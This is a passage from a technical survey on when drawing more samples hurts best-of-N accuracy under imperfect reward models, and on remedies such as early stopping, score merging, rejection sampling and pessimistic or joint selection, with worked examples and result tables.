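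| Reward model | All, no stopping | All, with rule | Subset, no stopping | Subset, with rule | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.037 | 0.079 | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.179 | 0.200 | 21.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 0.395 | 0.394 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.057 | 0.116 | 32.0% |

Across all questions, the rule saves between a fifth and a third of the samples with almost no loss of accuracy. With a planned budget of 256 samples, it saves 13% to 21% of them and lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

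Drawing fewer answers also saves samples, so we should compare the rule with a smaller fixed N. With the 1.7B model and a planned budget of 1,024, the rule saves 23.6% and reaches an accuracy of 0.358. If that saving is an average over all questions, the rule uses about 780 answers per question. We get the same accuracy for a fixed batch of 780 by interpolating between the published results for 512 and 1,024. The rule does better against a fixed batch of the same average size when the budget is 8,192, especially with RM-RB2, where it reaches 0.350 compared with about 0.342 for the fixed batch.

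Most of the improvement on the subset would occur even if the questions to stop early were chosen at random. With the 1.7B model, stopping a random 27.6% of questions at N = 32 would save about as many samples as the rule and raise accuracy on the subset from 0.037 to 0.070, compared with 0.079 under the rule. For the other three models, random stopping would also achieve roughly three quarters of the rule's gain. But it would lower the 1.7B model's accuracy over all questions from 0.373 to 0.360, while the rule keeps it at 0.373. The rule is therefore fairly good at choosing questions where stopping does little harm.

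### When the rule confuses correct and wrong answers

The rule mislabels the two groups if wrong answers have the higher mean score. What happens next depends on which group varies more:

- **Wrong answers vary more.** The higher-mean component then has the larger variance, so the rule never stops. Accuracy falls just as it would without the rule.
- **Correct answers vary more.** Accuracy first falls and then recovers. The rule mistakes the correct answers for the wrong ones and may stop before the recovery.

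Yano and colleagues found the second, more harmful pattern in 1.4% of cases. They suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1.0. Among cases with a gap that large, the harmful pattern makes up 0.4% of the total, and the pattern the rule is designed for makes up 57%, down from 71%.

A fixed gap of 1.0 doesn't mean the same thing for every reward model. On MATH problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mean scores of correct and wrong answers differ by about 0.9 for RM-RB2 but by 7 for the Llama-based Skywork model.

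These percentages also come from graded answers, whereas the rule estimates the groups from the scores. If only 2% of answers are correct, the first 32 contain no correct answer 52% of the time. Both fitted components then describe wrong answers, so the turnover scale is meaningless.

### Stopping when a better score isn't worth the cost

In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) instead study when the expected improvement in score is too small to justify generating another answer. They treat this as a Pandora's Box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes containing random prizes and keeps the best prize.

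If the score distribution is known, the best strategy uses a threshold τ at which the expected excess of a new score over τ equals the cost c of drawing it:

E[max(score − τ, 0)] = c.

We stop as soon as a score reaches τ. For example, if scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and we subtract 0.005 from the payoff for each draw, then τ = 0.9 and we need 10 draws on average.

In practice the distribution is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate an upper confidence bound on τ, which tightens with more draws, and stop drawing when the best score exceeds it. Since score scales differ between questions, they first rescale each score relative to the estimated 99th percentile for that question. On AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, two datasets of general requests to chatbots, their method matched the reward-model scores of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers.

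This rule can't detect a fall in accuracy, because it optimizes only the score. With a known distribution, it is rejection sampling with threshold τ. Suppose low, middle and high scores in our running example are worth 0, 1 and 2 points. If we subtract 0.2 points per draw, τ is 0.8, so we accept the first middle or high score and are correct 80% of the time. If we lower the penalty to 0.05 points, τ rises to 1.5. We then wait for a high score, which takes 10 draws on average instead of 2, and accuracy falls to 40%. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* also weighs the expected score against a penalty for generation, so it can't detect a fall either.

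Yano and colleagues compared their rule with five variants of this method at equal average compute, with a minimum of 32 answers for each. Accuracy was about the same at 64 answers per question. At 256, their rule reached 0.332, compared with 0.316 to 0.325 for the variants. The comparison measures correctness, which the cost-based method doesn't target, and doesn't include plain best-of-N at the same compute.

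### Setting a limit with graded answers

If we have graded answers to similar questions, we can use them to choose a maximum N. Gui and colleagues tested this on public data covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, with 32 answers per question. They split each task's questions into two halves. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average. If so, they chose a limit on N from that half and measured its effect on the other half.

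The few combinations of task and reward model that failed this check all involved code generation. The check reliably predicted where a limit would help, although ordinary rank accuracy predicted it about as well. Each limit applies to a whole task, so it can't prevent accuracy from falling on individual questions while the average rises. The data include only 32 answers per question, so they contain no information about larger batches.

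## Selection rules that stop extra samples from hurting

When the ROC curve is not concave, some high-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones, but best-of-N still picks them. Drawing fewer answers limits the harm but doesn't fix this problem. We can instead change the scores or the rule for choosing an answer.

### Merging and re-ranking scores

The simplest fix is to choose answers with the pool-adjacent-violators procedure, which we used earlier to draw a curve. We merge neighboring score levels when the higher level has lower precision, and we break ties within the merged level at random. This makes the ROC curve concave.

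In the running example, the high and middle levels merge into one level of 50 answers, 40 of them correct. Best-of-N accuracy becomes

A_N = 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5^N,

which rises from 0.5 toward 0.8 and never falls.

Merging two score levels can't lower accuracy at any N if the upper level is the less reliable one. When N is at least 2, answers in the upper level win more often than their share of the two levels' answers, so merging helps. High-scoring answers make up a fifth of the merged level, but with the original scores and N = 8 they win 57% of the time. Random tie-breaking within the merged level reduces that to a fifth.

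Re-ranking the levels by precision does better, with a ceiling of 0.9 in the running example, but it needs labels good enough to justify reversing the verifier's order. Suppose high-scoring answers are correct 90% of the time and middle-scoring ones 70%, and we know the second figure well but have graded only three high-scoring answers. If at least one of those three is wrong, which has a 27% chance of happening, we would estimate the top level's precision at two thirds or less and mistakenly rank the middle level first. Re-ranking would then lower the ceiling from 0.90 to 0.70. Merging the two levels would lower it to 0.74 if middle scores are four times as common as high ones, so merging isn't much safer when the top level is small. With ten graded high-scoring answers, the chance of this mistake drops to about 1%.

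Grading answers to many questions and learning one repair for all of them takes less work than repairing each question separately, but pooled precision can order the score levels differently from precision on a single question. When we pooled the running example with an easy question earlier, precision rose with the score, so there was nothing to merge, and accuracy on the running example would still fall with more samples. In our other earlier pair of questions, pooled precision fell as the score rose, although higher scores were better on each question. Merging would put all the answers in one level and leave average accuracy at 0.50. Re-ranking would reverse a useful verifier, and average accuracy would fall toward 0.45 instead of rising toward 0.55.

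### Accepting or rejecting each answer

If we merge levels until only two remain, we have a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. As we saw, its ROC curve is concave if it is no worse than chance, and in that case extra draws can't hurt best-of-N accuracy.

Many systems use a slightly different rule. They return a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects the whole batch. Let s = πT + (1 − π)F be the probability that the verifier accepts a given draw. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the probability that this rule returns a correct answer:

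(πT/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision of accepted answers, which is also the upper limit on accuracy as N grows. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer.

This probability never falls as N grows, even if T is below F, because an empty result counts as a failure and more draws make an empty result less likely. But it can stay below the accuracy of a single unselected draw, which is 0.50 in the running example. If we accept only high scores, the probability rises from 0.04 toward 0.40. If we also accept middle scores, it rises from 0.40 toward 0.80.

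Asking the verifier several times and taking a majority vote can raise or lower the ceiling. The same paper shows that the ceiling falls exactly when the vote raises F by a larger factor than T. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer with probability 0.9 per call, accepts one in five wrong answers with probability 0.8, and always rejects the other wrong answers. A majority of three calls raises T from 0.90 to 0.972, a factor of 1.08, but raises F from 0.16 to 0.179, a factor of 1.12. At π = 0.5, the ceiling drops from 0.849 to 0.844. Language model judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA.

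### When a wrong answer is worse than no answer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if the compute used for sampling is ignored. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the stricter HumanEval+ tests to measure correctness. As we saw, accuracy can't fall as attempts increase in this setup.

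The difference is in what they measured. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests received a penalty of between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best.

The penalty for wrong answers matters only because the rule can return nothing. Best-of-N always returns an answer, so with a penalty of c its expected reward is A_N − c(1 − A_N), which rises and falls with A_N. If the rule can abstain, more attempts produce more right answers and more wrong ones, in cases where it would otherwise have returned nothing.

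For a single question, this still doesn't produce a best number of attempts in the middle. If accepted answers have precision p, the expected reward after K attempts is

(1 − (1 − s)^K) × (p − c(1 − p)).

The second factor doesn't depend on K, so the reward either rises with every attempt or falls with every attempt. With c = 4, it rises only if p is above 0.8.

A finite best number of attempts comes from mixing easy and hard questions. Suppose an easy question has s = 0.5 and p = 1, while a hard one has s = 0.05 and p = 0.2. With c = 4, the average reward is 0.175 after one attempt, peaks at 0.229 after two, and is negative from eight attempts on. By then the easy question is almost always solved, and later attempts mostly add wrong answers to the hard one. Stroebl and colleagues explain their results the same way, noting that difficulty on these benchmarks is strongly bimodal and that the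 hard tasks produce more false positives.

The best number of attempts also varied between models. False positives became much more common with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but increased gradually for the Code Llama models, whose best number could be much higher. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, and they didn't estimate how much harm a wrong program does in practice.

### Rejection sampling

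Rejection sampling, which returns the first answer to reach a threshold, has no fixed batch size. If the threshold accepts a share s of all answers, the number of draws follows a geometric distribution, so

expected number of draws = 1/s = 1/(πT + (1 − π)F),

accuracy = πT/(πT + (1 − π)F).

In the running example, a threshold at "middle" gives an accuracy of 0.80 with two draws on average, while best-of-2 gives 0.63 and no batch size gets above 0.684.

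A stricter threshold requires more draws, and we want it to increase accuracy in return. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the accuracy formula by F shows that accuracy depends only on π and T/F, and rises with T/F. Stricter thresholds therefore never lower accuracy if and only if T(F)/F never increases with F. Dorner and colleagues write this condition as T − F × T′ ≥ 0, where T′ is the slope of the ROC curve.

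The ratio T/F is the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the curve. This slope never rises as we move right along a concave curve, but the same can be true of a curve with a dent. In our earlier example of a harmless dent, the segments have slopes of about 8.3, 0.23 and 0.62. The curve isn't concave because the slope rises from 0.23 to 0.62, but T/F still falls from 8.3 to 1.13 to 1. In terms of precision, the condition requires only that answers at the threshold are no more reliable than the average answer above it.

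The same condition also guarantees that extra draws never hurt best-of-N. The winner is a random draw from all answers that score above the second-highest score in the batch, so its chance of being correct is the average precision above that score. Another draw can raise the second-highest score but never lower it, so if average precision never falls as the threshold rises, A_N can't fall either. For N = 1 there is no second-highest score, and the average over all answers is π, the lowest value. Adding a little noise to the scores handles ties, as before. Concavity is therefore a stronger condition than this guarantee requires.

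### Why a fixed threshold beats a moving one

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same expected number of draws, as long as some threshold gives that many draws on average.

In best-of-N, an answer wins if it beats the best of the other N − 1 draws. That competitor acts as a threshold that moves from batch to batch. Let a be the share of all answers that score below it. On average, a equals (N − 1)/N. A wrong answer beats the competitor with probability ψ⁻¹(a), the false positive rate at that score, so

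best-of-N error = N(1 − π) × average of ψ⁻¹(a).

Rejection sampling with N expected draws accepts a share 1/N of all answers, so its threshold is always at a = (N − 1)/N, and

rejection sampling error = N(1 − π) × ψ⁻¹((N − 1)/N).

If the ROC curve is concave, ψ⁻¹ is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so best-of-N has at least as large an error.

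With a perfect verifier and π = 0.5, rejection sampling needs two draws on average and is always correct. Best-of-2 is correct only 75% of the time, because it draws a second answer even when the first is correct and stops after two even when both are wrong.

The next table compares the two methods on the running example. When no threshold uses exactly the right amount of compute, we accept a random share of the answers at one score level.

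| Draws (expected, for rejection sampling) | Best-of-N, original scores | Rejection sampling, original scores | Best-of-N, merged scores | Rejection sampling, merged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.612 | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 0.493 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With merged scores, the ROC curve is concave and rejection sampling is never less accurate than best-of-N. With the original scores, rejection sampling is much more accurate at 2 draws but less accurate at 8 and 16, because a strict threshold accepts mostly high-scoring answers. Rejection sampling lets us choose a threshold that avoids a non-concave part of the curve near the origin, but it doesn't make the curve concave.

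Rejection sampling and best-of-N approach the same accuracy limit, the local precision at the top of the score range. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one (T(0) > 0), rejection sampling reaches an accuracy of 1 with 1/(πT(0)) expected draws, while best-of-N approaches 1 as N grows.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N at the same average number of draws, on single GSM8K questions and on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 benchmarks. This held even for Llama-3.2-3B, whose ROC curve is partly non-concave. On the full benchmarks, the accuracy gap closed as the number of draws grew.

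*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* uses a different framework and finds that methods like rejection sampling do better when coverage is low, while best-of-N does better when it is high. Coverage there means a ratio that compares the generator's answers with a target distribution, not pass@N.

### The practical drawbacks of rejection sampling

We can control the number of draws only through the threshold, and the same threshold can require two draws on one question and two hundred on another. The number also varies between runs on the same question. If the threshold accepts one answer in ten, the average is 10 draws, but 12% of runs take more than 20. The draws happen one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate the whole batch in parallel.

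A cap on the number of draws prevents endless runs. Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 draws on the full benchmarks and counted the result as wrong if the verifier had accepted nothing. With a cap of N, rejection sampling has the same accuracy as choosing a random accepted answer from a batch of N, since the first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as any other, but it uses fewer draws. With a middle threshold and a cap of four in the running example, both rules return a correct answer 75% of the time, but rejection sampling needs 1.875 draws on average instead of four.

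Coarse scores also limit how many draws rejection sampling can use. Dorner and colleagues found that it often stopped after a few draws even at the highest threshold, presumably because the judges gave many answers the maximum score. We can reject some of those answers at random to use more draws, but this doesn't improve accuracy.

The hardest part is choosing the threshold. In the running example, the strictest threshold is the worst, and we need graded answers to discover this.

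### Selecting less sharply

A softer rule than best-of-N favors high scores without committing to the highest.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives an answer with score r the weight

max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where β sets how cautious the rule is, and λ is chosen so that the average weight is 1. The rule works in two steps:

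1. Draw N answers and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Draw new answers and accept each with probability proportional to its weight. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random draw if N answers go by without an acceptance.

Suppose the low, middle and high scores in the running example are 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.3, λ is 0, and the rule rejects every low-scoring answer and accepts half of the middle-scoring answers and all of the high-scoring ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers have middle scores, so accuracy approaches (2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.4 = 0.733 as N grows, while best-of-N accuracy approaches 0.4.

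When β is 0.05 or below, the rule accepts only high-scoring answers and accuracy again approaches 0.4. As β grows, the weights become nearly equal and accuracy approaches the 0.5 of a random draw. The values of the scores matter too, not just their order, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

Caution can lower accuracy when the ROC curve is already concave. If we re-rank the levels so that middle-scoring answers are worth 1 and high-scoring ones 0.5, the same rule with β = 0.3 approaches an accuracy of 0.867, while best-of-N approaches 0.9.

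Huang and colleagues prove guarantees in terms of two quantities. One is ε, the root mean squared difference between the verifier's score and the true quality of an answer. The other is a coverage coefficient C, which measures how much more often an ideal policy gives its answers than the generator does. If the ideal policy returns a random one of the generator's correct answers, C = 1/π. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the ideal policy is at most

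- C/N + ε√N for best-of-N, and
- ε√C + βC + ε²/β for InferenceTimePessimism, once N is at least about 1/β.

The first bound eventually grows with N, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N gets worse at that rate. The second bound doesn't contain N, and with the best choice of β it is of order ε√C. In general, no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

The paper calls this property "scaling-monotonic", but accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees, as a footnote acknowledges. The bound can also be too loose to help. In the running example, ε² is 0.26 and the bound's three terms add up to about 2.2, although a shortfall can't exceed 1.

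For right-or-wrong questions, InferenceTimePessimism's theoretical advantage over a well-tuned best-of-N is also small. If the ideal policy picks at random among the generator's correct answers, a second theorem in the paper gives best-of-N nearly the same guarantee at the best N. InferenceTimePessimism adds protection against choosing too large an N, but we still have to choose β, and the best β depends on ε and C, which we usually don't know.

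In one experiment on GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic rule kept its gains. The rule's reported performance was essentially monotonic in N for any fixed β, but choosing β well was important.

A more common way to soften selection weights each answer by exp(r/β). This maximizes the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers is from the generator's. Huang and colleagues note that this rule can fail to achieve the optimal guarantee whatever the value of β. Dorner and colleagues show that, with pass/fail scores, it becomes rejection sampling as β approaches 0. Reinforcement learning often maximizes the same objective, so a model trained to score well on an imperfect verifier may have the same accuracy ceiling.

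*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects an answer to each question. It argues that selection should be bolder when scores are light-tailed, because an unusually high score may then mark an unusually good answer, and more cautious when they are heavy-tailed. The method sets its selection rule using the Hill estimator, which measures the tail by averaging how far the logarithms of the largest scores lie above a cutoff. It did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

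However, the tail of the pooled scores doesn't show whether correct or wrong answers dominate it. In our Gaussian example where wrong answers' scores vary more, both groups have light tails, but best-of-N accuracy still falls toward 0 as N grows. A rule that favors high scores more strongly when the tail is light would reduce accuracy in that case.

HedgeTune (Khalaf et al.) also tunes how strongly to select. Any such tuning must allow for accuracy that changes direction more than once, as it does in our four-level example.

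### Scoring answers together

All the rules so far score each answer without using the rest of the batch. The joint verifier that Kim and colleagues trained instead uses both the generator's internal representations of the whole batch and the share of answers that reach the same result.

This can help with the kind of fault in the running example. If a polished but wrong solution gets a high score, and most of the plainer solutions agree on a different result, a joint verifier can use that agreement to lower the score. Majority voting also uses agreement, but it can't choose a minority answer. In one problem from the Omni-MATH benchmark, only one of 16 answers was correct. A simple verifier gave it the highest score, but weighting the scores by votes lowered its rank because no other answer agreed with it.

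Kim and colleagues checked that the gain came from giving the verifier the other answers. When they trained the same architecture on single answers, it was no better calibrated than a much simpler verifier. The joint verifier was also robust to unreliable information about which answers agree. On Omni-MATH with 64 answers, replacing the agreement check with coin flips lowered its accuracy only from 0.348 to 0.336, while accuracy with vote-weighted scores from the simple verifier fell from 0.321 to 0.246.

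The concavity guarantee doesn't cover this verifier. An extra answer can lower the score of a correct one that would otherwise have been selected.

The method also requires access to the generator's internal states, which most commercial models don't provide, and its computation grows with the square of N. It is still far faster than asking a language model to compare the answers in writing. Scoring 16 answers took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for one such method.
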